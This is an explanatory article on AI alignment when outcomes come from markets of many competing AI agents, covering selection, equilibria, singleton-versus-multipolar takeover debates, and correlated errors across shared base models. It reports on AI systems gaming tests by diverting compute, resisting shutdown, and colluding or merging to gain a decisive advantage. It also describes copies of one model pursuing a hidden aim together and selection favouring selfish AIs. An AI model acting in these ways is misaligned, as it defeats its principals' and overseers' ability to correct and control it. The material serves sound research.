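# How alignment research assumptions change if outcomes emerge from markets rather than agents

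## What does it mean for a market to decide the outcome?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Much of its theory is about one very capable system and the people who build it. Its best-known problems are how those people can tell the system what they want, check what it is doing, and switch it off if something is wrong. But many firms now use AI systems, and these systems increasingly trade and compete on price with one another. The outcome then depends on how their choices combine and which systems prosper, and any one system's goal may explain very little of it.

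A haulage company might hand its daily management to an AI. The owner wants profitable deliveries, but training has left the AI with a slightly different goal, to maximise the number of parcels that drivers scan as delivered. Drivers soon scan parcels that are still in the depot, and customers leave. The trouble ends when somebody finds and corrects the faulty goal. In a second case, an industry has a hundred haulage companies, each with an AI that faithfully follows its owner's instructions to keep costs down and obey the law. One AI notices that the law allows lorries to go longer between services than is usual in the trade. It lengthens the gaps, and the other ninety-nine do the same. Crashes multiply, insurers raise premiums for the whole trade, and every owner ends up poorer. An engineer who inspects the AIs one at a time will find nothing to repair, because each is following its owner's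 instructions.

Suppose that stretching the gaps saves a company 3 a week, and that each company that does so adds 0.1 a week to each of the hundred companies' insurance bills, including its own. A company that stretches alone gains 3, pays 0.1 and is 2.9 better off. When all hundred stretch, each gains 3, pays 10 and is 7 worse off. Yet a company that went back to the old schedule by itself would give up 3 to save 0.1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by departing alone. The 3 a week that a careful company forgoes is its safety cost, which is what it loses in speed, price or quality by being safer than its rivals. The insurance bill also contains an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. Each company's decision to stretch adds 10 a week to premiums across the trade, and other companies pay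 9.9 of that.

Both halves of the contrast have rough counterparts in experiments. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who pushed for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to please, which would be a slightly wrong goal for a shopkeeper, but it also blamed poor tools and memory. Either way, only one shop lost money, and better instructions or training for one model could reduce the losses.

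*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five AI-run firms selling the same good for 365 days to customers who each compared three prices. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran all the firms, they undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. The figure was 67% with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and zero with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each rate is based on only three runs, so 87% means 13 firms out of 15. The simulation also differs from the haulage story, because a firm that sells below cost is usually making a mistake of its own. Bankruptcy rates varied between models under identical rules, so the market's structure was only part of the cause.

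### The terms, and what alignment research tries to do

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as the owner of a haulage company. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. He used the name "intent alignment" for the same idea in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Some writers also require an aligned AI's actions to be good. By Christiano's narrower definition, all hundred haulage AIs are aligned.

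Selection is the growth of some types of firm or AI relative to others because they earn, copy or attract more. If companies that service their lorries less often spend the savings on more lorries, after some years most lorries will belong to such companies, even if no company changes its policy.

Four lines of alignment research recur below. The first is corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' power to correct it and any new systems it builds. These requirements are hard to meet because a system with almost any goal will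 achieve more of that goal if it stays switched on, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

Reward modelling relies on the fact that people find it easier to judge an answer than to write down what makes answers good. People compare or grade an AI's outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then use its scores to train the AI, hoping they will stand in for human judgement in the many cases no person has looked at. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way.

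Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, check what AI systems do and can intervene. A person cannot read everything a fast system produces, so researchers also design schemes in which one AI checks another and people review a sample or the disputed cases.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Training adjusts billions of numbers whose values no designer picks, so even a system's builders do not know in advance how it reaches its answers. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to concepts or aims, partly to detect bad goals hidden behind good behaviour.

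### Three assumptions

A result in any of these areas may depend on what is in the world besides the AI. Three assumptions matter here, and their labels were coined for this reference.

The one-decider assumption is that one AI's behaviour determines the outcome. It holds if there is a decisive AI, meaning a single system or tightly united group whose choices settle the outcome whatever others do. It fails in a multipolar world, where there are several AI systems or AI-equipped powers and none is decisive. The one-principal assumption is that the AI answers to one person or body with one set of wishes. The no-selection assumption is that designers, rather than competition, determine which AI systems exist and spread.

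Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold. An experiment by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, comes close to a case where only the one-decider assumption fails. They trained one copy of an older OpenAI language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two shared the goal of clearing a path for emergency vehicles but failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. If one city owned both cars, there would be one principal and no competition, but the cars would still block the ambulance. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows that such failures are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

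The one-principal assumption would fail if a single AI allocated all the water in a river basin on behalf of both a city and the farmers upstream. The AI would have no rival and its designers would have chosen it deliberately, but "what the principal wants" would have no single meaning when both groups wanted the same water. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the general point that a system can perform almost perfectly and in full view and still be misaligned because it serves one group's goals at another's expense. LaCroix also divides alignment into three parts: objectives, information and principals. Only the principals part corresponds to an assumption tested here, because the scheme has no separate part for the number of AI systems or for competition between them.

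A case that breaks only the no-selection assumption is harder to construct. Suppose an electricity monopoly with one owner runs its grid with one AI at a time. Every year, variants of that AI compete on running costs, the one with the lowest costs takes over, and altered copies of it enter the next contest. Within a decade, the grid may be run by an AI that skimps on the kinds of maintenance whose neglect shows only later. That trait would have spread because it cut running costs, even though no designer asked for it. Real markets seldom isolate one assumption this way, and in the haulage industry all three can fail together.

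Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, claim that the majority of today's safety and alignment methods come from research with a single powerful AI in mind. The methods they name are:

- RLHF;
- constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles;
- process supervision, which rewards sound steps of reasoning as well as correct final answers;
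- value alignment, which includes the question of whose values a system should follow;
- chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a checker reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

They accept that this focus would be appropriate if the first artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, were a single agent built by one institution. But they worry that general capability may first appear in a network of narrower agents that delegate to and buy from one another.

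The claim is plausible, but Tomašev and colleagues support it with examples rather than a count of papers. Hammond and colleagues agree that the vast majority of safety research concerns one AI, often with one human in the background, but the two works are not fully independent because Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier contributed to both. There are also exceptions. Hammond and colleagues point out that many safety proposals are implicitly multi-agent, such as those in which one AI oversees another. Under the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the models are meant to follow the company's guidelines and benefit both operators and users, so a single AI already answers to several parties. A method developed for a single AI may also work in other settings. Tomašev and colleagues include the safety of individual agents as one of the four layers in their proposal, alongside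 market design, monitoring and regulation.

### Failures of interaction and failures of selection

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI systems by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together, as the two cars did. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and reach an outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Conflict in this sense doesn't require ill will, so it includes the hundred haulage companies, which would all gain from a return to the old schedule. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard case is rivals keeping prices above the competitive level, whether they agreed to do so or merely learned to.

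Markets make it hard in practice to prevent conflict between AIs without also allowing collusion. An agreement among haulage AIs to service lorries more often would protect the owners and other road users, while an agreement on delivery charges would cheat customers, and the same AIs might make both agreements through the same channel. A designer therefore cannot simply train the AIs always to cooperate or always to refuse.

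Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind these three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that belong only to the group) and multi-agent security. Unlike most of the others, selection pressure changes who takes part. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from competitive pressure, which can be present even where nothing adapts.

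A failure of interaction needs no change in the population. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives an economic model of one. Each firm's AI controls computing capacity A and diverts an amount b of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work that the test should measure. It chooses b to maximise

m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the profit from the capacity left for useful work, f is the score that the AI gets from the diverted part, and X is the total diversion in the economy. As X rises, a loss common to all firms becomes more likely, so m, the share of profit that firms can expect to keep, falls, but f does not. Useful work therefore earns less when other AIs divert a great deal, which makes diversion relatively more attractive. The same AIs with the same objectives can settle at a low or a high level of diversion.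 Pinter's agents are not intent-aligned, since their owners place no value on the score, so interaction here magnifies a fault that each agent already has. The high-diversion equilibrium is only a possibility. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers produced a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion.

A failure of selection changes the makeup of the population. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies AI-run farms that trade hops and barley to make beer. Each farm sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the remaining 1 − s in expansion, and its chance of taking over a vacant farm is proportional to that investment. Suppose 100 farms each produce one unit of beer, and fifty share half of it while fifty share none. The sharing farms invest 25 units in total and the others 50, so the farms that give humans nothing win,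 on average, two of every three vacancies. Human consumption falls even if no farm changes its principles. In Chassang's simulations with language models, the farms could also revise their principles between rounds. Simple altruism disappeared quickly, while other principles lasted longer, including some that restrict trade with selfish partners.

We can distinguish the two kinds of failure by imagining the population frozen. If no haulage company could grow, shrink or close, the stretched service gaps would remain, because each company would still save 3 by stretching them. If Chassang's farms were frozen in the same way, with their principles held fixed, the decline would stop at once. This test helps show which remedies would work. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026), which deals with electronic financial markets, argues that misaligned incentives can come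 from the rules through which agents interact as well as from the agents' own objectives. A legal limit on service gaps would be a change to such rules, and the hundred AIs, which already obey the law, would comply without retraining. Retraining fifty selfish farms to share would help humans for a while. But if one farm stayed selfish or later became selfish again, it would expand faster than its neighbours unless the rules of trade or expansion also changed.

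## Will one AI dominate, or will many compete?

A farm that keeps outgrowing its neighbours may eventually hold nearly all the land. Then no market is left to reform, and how much beer people get depends on the aims of that farm's AI. Competition between AI systems matters for alignment only if several of them stay strong enough for long enough that none can ignore the rest. People who study AI have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether that will happen.

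### The case for a decisive AI

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A singleton is a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency, such as a world government or an AI, that can prevent any threat to its position. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the usual route to a singleton a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Whether the first project to build a highly capable AI gets such an advantage depends largely on how fast the AI then improves. If it goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in hours or days, a second project is unlikely to be at the same stage at the same time. If this takes decades, rivals have time to copy, hire and spy, and several projects will probably advance together.

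Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued for the fast end of that range. An AI that is good at AI research can improve its own design, which makes it better at the next round of research. Yudkowsky compared this recursive self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron sets off slightly less than one more on average but grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more than one. Small changes in design might also produce disproportionately large gains in ability, as the modest differences between human and chimpanzee brains seem to have done. If this is right, a project a few weeks ahead could complete the process before anyone else starts it. The first AI's goals would then be the only ones that mattered, and its builders would have no second chance to get them right.

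Another argument is that several powerful AIs may appear but would not go on competing. Suppose two AIs control 100 units of resources between them. A fight would destroy 30 units and leave the other 70 to the winner, and the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning. On average, the stronger AI would get 42 units from fighting and the weaker 28, so both prefer a peaceful split of 60 and 40. People in similar situations often fail to reach a deal because neither side trusts the other to keep it. AIs might do better if each could inspect the other's program. They could also build a joint successor that gives a weight of 0.6 to one AI's goals and 0.4 to the other's, and hand everything over to it. Bostrom discusses unification by treaty as one way a multipolar world could still end in a singleton.

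The argument is weakest where it relies on inspection. Even the builders of today's neural networks cannot determine a system's goals by examining its internals, and an AI would have to do this with a rival that has reasons to cheat. An intent-aligned AI also should not give away its principal's assets, so a merger would need the consent of the owners and perhaps of a competition authority. The argument works best for AIs that have already escaped control.

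### The case for many

The economist Robin Hanson answered Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help it build better tools. He thought it would not pull away from the rest of the economy, because progress usually comes from many small innovations, most of them made elsewhere. A firm that trades benefits from these innovations but reveals its own to others, and it would fall behind if it kept to itself. Yudkowsky replied that two AIs with different designs might be unable to swap improvements the way firms do. Much of their disagreement is about how easily a rival can copy what the leader has learned. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described an economy of human minds copied onto computers, in which competition among the copies pushes wages down to about the cost of running one.

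Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), accepted that AI would speed up AI research but saw no need for a single self-improving agent. One service could write code, another test it and a third design chips, each with a bounded task. The industry would then improve its AI without any one system improving itself.

Tomašev and colleagues, building on Drexler, are concerned that a network of narrower agents could become generally capable, which they call the patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis. In their example, one agent takes an order for a financial report and delegates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third pulls figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Such a network might become generally capable gradually, as skills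 accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for routing tasks. This might also go unrecognised, because developers test systems individually and the general capability would belong to the network as a whole.

Their economic argument is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper models that are good enough, and specialists emerge to serve particular needs. Some evidence from late 2026 supports this. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Models' skills also remain uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

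However, a single company can offer both expensive and cheap models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 for its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol scores about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, at about 15% of the cost per task. Because buyers can switch to a cheaper model without switching companies, the argument from cost supports a variety of agents better than a variety of developers.

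### How long a lead has to be

Both camps can agree that for one AI to dominate, the time its capability takes to double must be much shorter than its lead over the nearest rival, and it must turn the resulting advantage into power before rivals catch up or combine against it.

Let L be the lead in months and d the doubling time. If the rival later follows the same path at the same speed, the leader's advantage reaches

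2^(L/d).

If the leader is six months ahead and capability doubles every month, the leader becomes 2^6 = 64 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader becomes only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable. Suppose, for illustration, that overpowering a rival takes a tenfold advantage. With monthly doubling, the leader reaches that advantage after 3.3 months and has another 2.7 months to act before the rival starts growing, while with yearly doubling it never reaches it. A six-month lead produces a tenfold advantage only if the doubling time is below about 1.8 months.

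The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which is disputed. If capability I grows at the rate c·I^a, the doubling time is constant only when a = 1. When a = ½, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the ratio between the leader's capability and that of a rival six months behind steadily shrinks. When a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and a small lead can become enormous.

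Nobody has measured *a* for an AI that improves itself. Some circumstantial evidence suggests it is below 1. Equal gains in a model's accuracy have tended to require ever larger increases in computing power, and training a successor commonly takes months. Hardware also slows self-improvement. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. But a better algorithm needs no new chips, and developers can improve the software around a model in days.

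Turning capability into power takes time too. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. An AI that relied on earning money or winning elections would probably need years. Sabotaging rivals' training runs by cyberattack would be much quicker, but the defenders would have AIs nearly as good as the attacker's. Hacking skill also spreads beyond the leaders. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, used published security fixes to work out how to break into six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

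Rivals can also join forces. A leader with 40% of the world's AI capability outmatches each of three rivals with 20%, but the three together have 60%. They would have to notice the danger before it was too late, and they would have little time to do so if capability doubled every month.

### How close the leaders were in late 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169 in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, up from 157 for a smaller Google model about five weeks earlier. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly matched it.

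The ranking also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. On the 206 professional tasks that Kan and colleagues use, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first despite doing poorly in software engineering.

Index points give a rough idea of leads, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because they are not multiples of capability. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, a score of 150. From there to 174, the record rose by about 1.6 points a month, so Fable 5.2's five-point jump equals about three months of progress at that rate. A three-month lead would yield a tenfold advantage only if capability doubled every 27 days. If the true lead was the eight days before OpenAI matched it, capability would need to double in less than two and a half days.

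Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how fast know-how spreads beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Estimates of the gap in cyber skills are longer, at six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and four to seven in a British government institute's analysis, described in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones.

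Scores for released models can also hide a lead. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and a company could use one to build its successor while the public rankings showed a tie. Even an ordinary launch involves some delay, as when Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October.

Google DeepMind's statements about self-improvement are mixed. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported, the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*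 (2026). He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also credited it with improving the company's competitive position, a claim that a company has reason to make.

The two statements can both be true, because AI may do a large share of the work while research problems get harder, so overall progress stays steady. Neither statement includes a doubling time. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

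For now, the public evidence points to several competing AIs rather than one dominant one. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky would also expect a close race before one project broke away. If AIs doing AI research cut the doubling time to a few weeks, a three-month lead would start to matter a great deal.

### Many agents on few base models

A market with many AI agents may have fewer independent participants than it seems to. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that at the upper end, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. But few companies can train a strong model, so most agents are likely to share a small number of base models, the large trained networks that many products run on.

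Statisticians have a formula for what this does to a crowd's reliability. If n agents make errors with an average correlation of r between pairs, their average judgement is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. Divide a million agents equally among three base models. Assume that agents on the same model always err together and that agents on different models err independently. Then r is about 1/3, and the million agents are worth three. If errors on different models also have a correlation of 0.5, r rises to 2/3 and the million are worth one and a half.

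Several studies have found that different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of over 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a link between the models. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so competition to build better models may not make them more independent.

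*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied across questions and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, or from wrong options written to be tempting.

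Shared errors weaken the usual remedy of taking a vote among several models. If fifteen independent advisers were each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

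These studies mostly used test questions, and agreement on wrong answers differs from r, so we cannot infer from them how many independent agents a real market contains. Agents built on the same base model also differ in their instructions, tools and principals. Two haulage AIs that share a model can compete hard for the same customer. But if that model underestimates brake wear, both may lengthen the time between services in the same week, along with every other company that uses it.

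A shared goal would matter more than a shared blind spot. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may find it easier to coordinate because they have fewer conflicting aims. That helps when a company wants a thousand agents to finish a project. But if training had left the model with a hidden aim, copies working for rival firms could pursue it together without bargaining or merging first. A model that ran a third of the economy's agents might then come close to being a decisive AI, even though every agent had a different owner.

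## What does competition select for?

As long as no single AI determines the outcome, the mix of AIs in a market can keep changing. For example, one haulage company might switch to a cheaper model, another might copy a rival's agent, and a third might go bankrupt and stop running its AI. After a few years the industry may be using quite different AIs, even if nobody planned the change.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions under which such change is natural selection. Members of the population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions are not specific to genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to web browsers. Browsers differed in their features, new versions built on old ones, and users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for rivals such as Google's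 Chrome. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design has also spread through a competitor.

### How fast an advantage spreads

Biologists and economists describe selection with the replicator equation. Let x be a type's share of the market, g its growth rate, and ḡ the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. Then

dx/dt = x(g − ḡ).

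A type gains share when it grows faster than the average. It can also lose share while growing, if others grow faster.

Say that haulage companies with a new AI have 1% of the market and grow 1% a month faster than the rest. At the start the old type is 99 times as large as the new one, and that ratio shrinks by 1% a month. The two types are equal after

ln 99 / 0.01 ≈ 460 months,

or about 38 years. If the new type grows 10% a month faster, it needs only 46 months. Few industries stay the same for 38 years, so a 1% advantage may disappear or reverse before it changes much. A 10% advantage can remake a market before a slow regulator has finished studying it.

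The equation does not imply that selection improves the market. For example, haulage companies that skimp on servicing earn more than careful ones, no matter how many companies already skimp. If companies reinvest their profits, selection therefore moves the industry steadily towards a state in which every company skimps and all are worse off than if none did.

Selection can also spread traits that nobody chose. In a simple case of the Price equation, the average level of a trait in the population changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with growth. If buyers pick a base model because it is cheap, and that model happens to underestimate brake wear, the error will spread with the model.

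### Survival without intent

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) uses evolutionary reasoning to explain business behaviour without assuming that firms maximise profit. It argues that firms can't do so under uncertainty, because every decision has a range of possible results and nobody knows which will happen. But a firm can survive by making a profit, even if it isn't the maximum. For that, it only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may not be maximising profit either.

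Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be after a day, although no traveller planned anything. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. In the same way, a rise in wages can shift an industry towards machinery even if every owner truthfully denies having adjusted the workforce. Firms that already had few workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, and more of them survive.

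Luck can look like skill in a competitive market. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long run of success therefore proves little about skill until we know how many players started. In AI markets, people can launch agents by the million, and some will have excellent records by chance. Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, and he called imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms that copy a lucky agent will spread its behavior even if that behavior didn't contribute to its success.

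Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave as if they were maximising profit because those that fall far short of it tend to go out of business. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which are arranged as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. If so, economists could keep their usual models without worrying about what managers really think. Alchian, more cautiously, had expected selection to find the best of what firms had actually tried, which might be far from the best possible.

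Sidney Winter, in work published from 1964 onwards, asked what would have to be true for Friedman's argument to hold. A firm that acts profitably this year must keep doing so, or its success will have no lasting effect on the industry. It must also use its profits to expand, which an owner who is content with the firm's size may not do. New firms with unprofitable habits must not enter as fast as old ones fail. And selection can only test how a firm behaves in conditions that have occurred. Two firms may set identical prices through twenty years of steady demand, and selection will not favour either, even if one would respond disastrously to a slump.

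Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory around the first of these points in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They proposed that firms pass on routines from year to year, which are settled ways of making things, hiring, setting prices and deciding how much to invest. Routines consist largely of staff habits, and much of the knowledge in them is hard to write down. A firm searches for new routines mainly when the old ones give poor results. Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms, none of which maximised profit, and its growth in output, capital and wages resembled American data from the first half of the twentieth century.

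AI systems meet some of Winter's conditions better than firms do. A firm that wants a rival's routines has to guess at them or hire away its staff, whereas a trained network can be copied exactly. Expansion is also easier, since a company needs only computing power to run a thousand more copies of a successful agent. But resemblance is weaker between versions of a model, because developers retrain their models often and the new version may behave quite differently. Winter's point about untested conditions also applies fully to AIs. A market can select them for years on how they behave in ordinary trading without selecting at all on how they would behave in a crisis.

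### Who survives in a market for bets

Economists have also proved theorems about which traders end up with the wealth in complete financial markets, where for every possible future event people can buy a security that pays out if it happens. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient traders in these markets, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley proved that beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives. A discount factor, written β, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to consumption one period from now compared with consumption today. Patient people have a high one.

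Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work through a case that shows the mechanism. In each period either A or B happens. A trader who thinks A has probability q spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth and invests the rest, putting the fraction q of it on A. The price of a security that pays 1 if A happens then equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. If A does happen, and the traders are equally patient, each one's share of total wealth changes by the rule

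new share = old share × q / price of A.

Traders' shares follow the discrete-time replicator equation, so a trader gains share if they gave the event that occurred a higher probability than the average trader did.

Suppose the true chance of A is 50% and two traders start with half the wealth each. The first believes the chance is 50% and the second believes it is 60%, so the price of A is 0.55. If A happens, the second trader's share rises to 54.5%. If B happens, it falls to 44.4%. The loss is larger than the gain, so after one A and one B the accurate trader is 4% richer than the other. As the less accurate trader loses wealth, that trader's belief has less influence on the price. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares follow the same rule a statistician would use to update the probabilities of rival theories.

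For the general case, Blume and Easley define a survival index,

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all possible events, p is an event's true probability and q is the probability that the trader gives it. The sum, known as relative entropy, measures how wrong the trader is, and equals zero only for someone who is exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

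A trader's patience can make up for errors in belief. The trader who believes 60% has a penalty of about 0.020. With a discount factor of 0.98, that trader has an index of −0.041. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95, their index is lower, at −0.051, so the accurate trader vanishes. In the long run the market will price A at 60%, even though A happens half the time.

The index includes no other taste. Traders who are equally patient and accurate have the same prospects whether they are cautious or bold, and whether they spend on yachts or hospitals. This is rather encouraging for AI, because it describes a competitive market that does not select for or against most of what its members value.

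However, the result needs strong assumptions. Blume and Easley show that it can fail when markets are incomplete. Consider a farmer who wrongly expects a drought and saves heavily for it. In a complete market, a better-informed neighbour could sell the farmer overpriced drought insurance every year and slowly take the farmer's wealth. If nobody sells such insurance, the farmer keeps saving and may end up richer than the neighbour. How much the farmer saves depends on how much they dislike risk, so risk aversion now affects who survives, which it did not in the complete market.

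Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann reached a similar conclusion about noise traders, who buy and sell on mistaken beliefs. In their 1990 model, noise traders' changes of mood make an asset riskier to hold, which deters sensible investors who may need to sell soon. The noise traders hold more of the risky asset and can earn more on average as a result. In a 1991 paper, they showed that investors who underestimate risk can come to own most of the wealth.

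The theorems also leave out crime. Everyone in Blume and Easley's market keeps their contracts and owns what they have paid for, so traders gain nothing by lying or stealing. Many traits that people fear in AI could not help a trader in that market, so the proofs don't show whether real markets would favour those traits.

### How strongly real markets select

A theorem about the long run may matter little if selection is slow. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson (2008) studied American plants that make simple products such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and ice. Most productivity research measures output in dollars, which mixes up efficiency with the ability to charge a high price. For these products they had physical quantities, so they could separate the two. Efficient plants tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency and strong demand both helped a plant survive, but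 differences in demand mattered more. Markets select on profit, and a plant can be profitable because it has loyal customers nearby.

Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues (2010) found even weaker selection among French and Italian manufacturers. Some firms were far more productive and profitable than others in the same industry, and the differences lasted for years, yet these firms did not grow much faster than the rest. If AI markets resemble these industries, traits that help a little will take decades to spread, and the 460-month example is a better guide than the 46-month one.

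Selection may be faster among AIs than among the manufacturers in these studies. The manufacturers had to build plants and train staff to grow, and their customers had habits and delivery contracts. Many AI customers can switch models by editing a line of software. But the finding about demand probably applies to AIs too. An AI may spread because it comes with office software that a firm already uses, or because people enjoy talking to it, even if it isn't better at the work.

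### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks thinks that selection among AIs will be strong and will favour selfish ones. A selfish AI, in his sense, acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, but it need not have bad intent. He argues that competition between companies and between countries will override many of the choices designers would like to make, and that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour except in special conditions, which he does not expect AI to meet.

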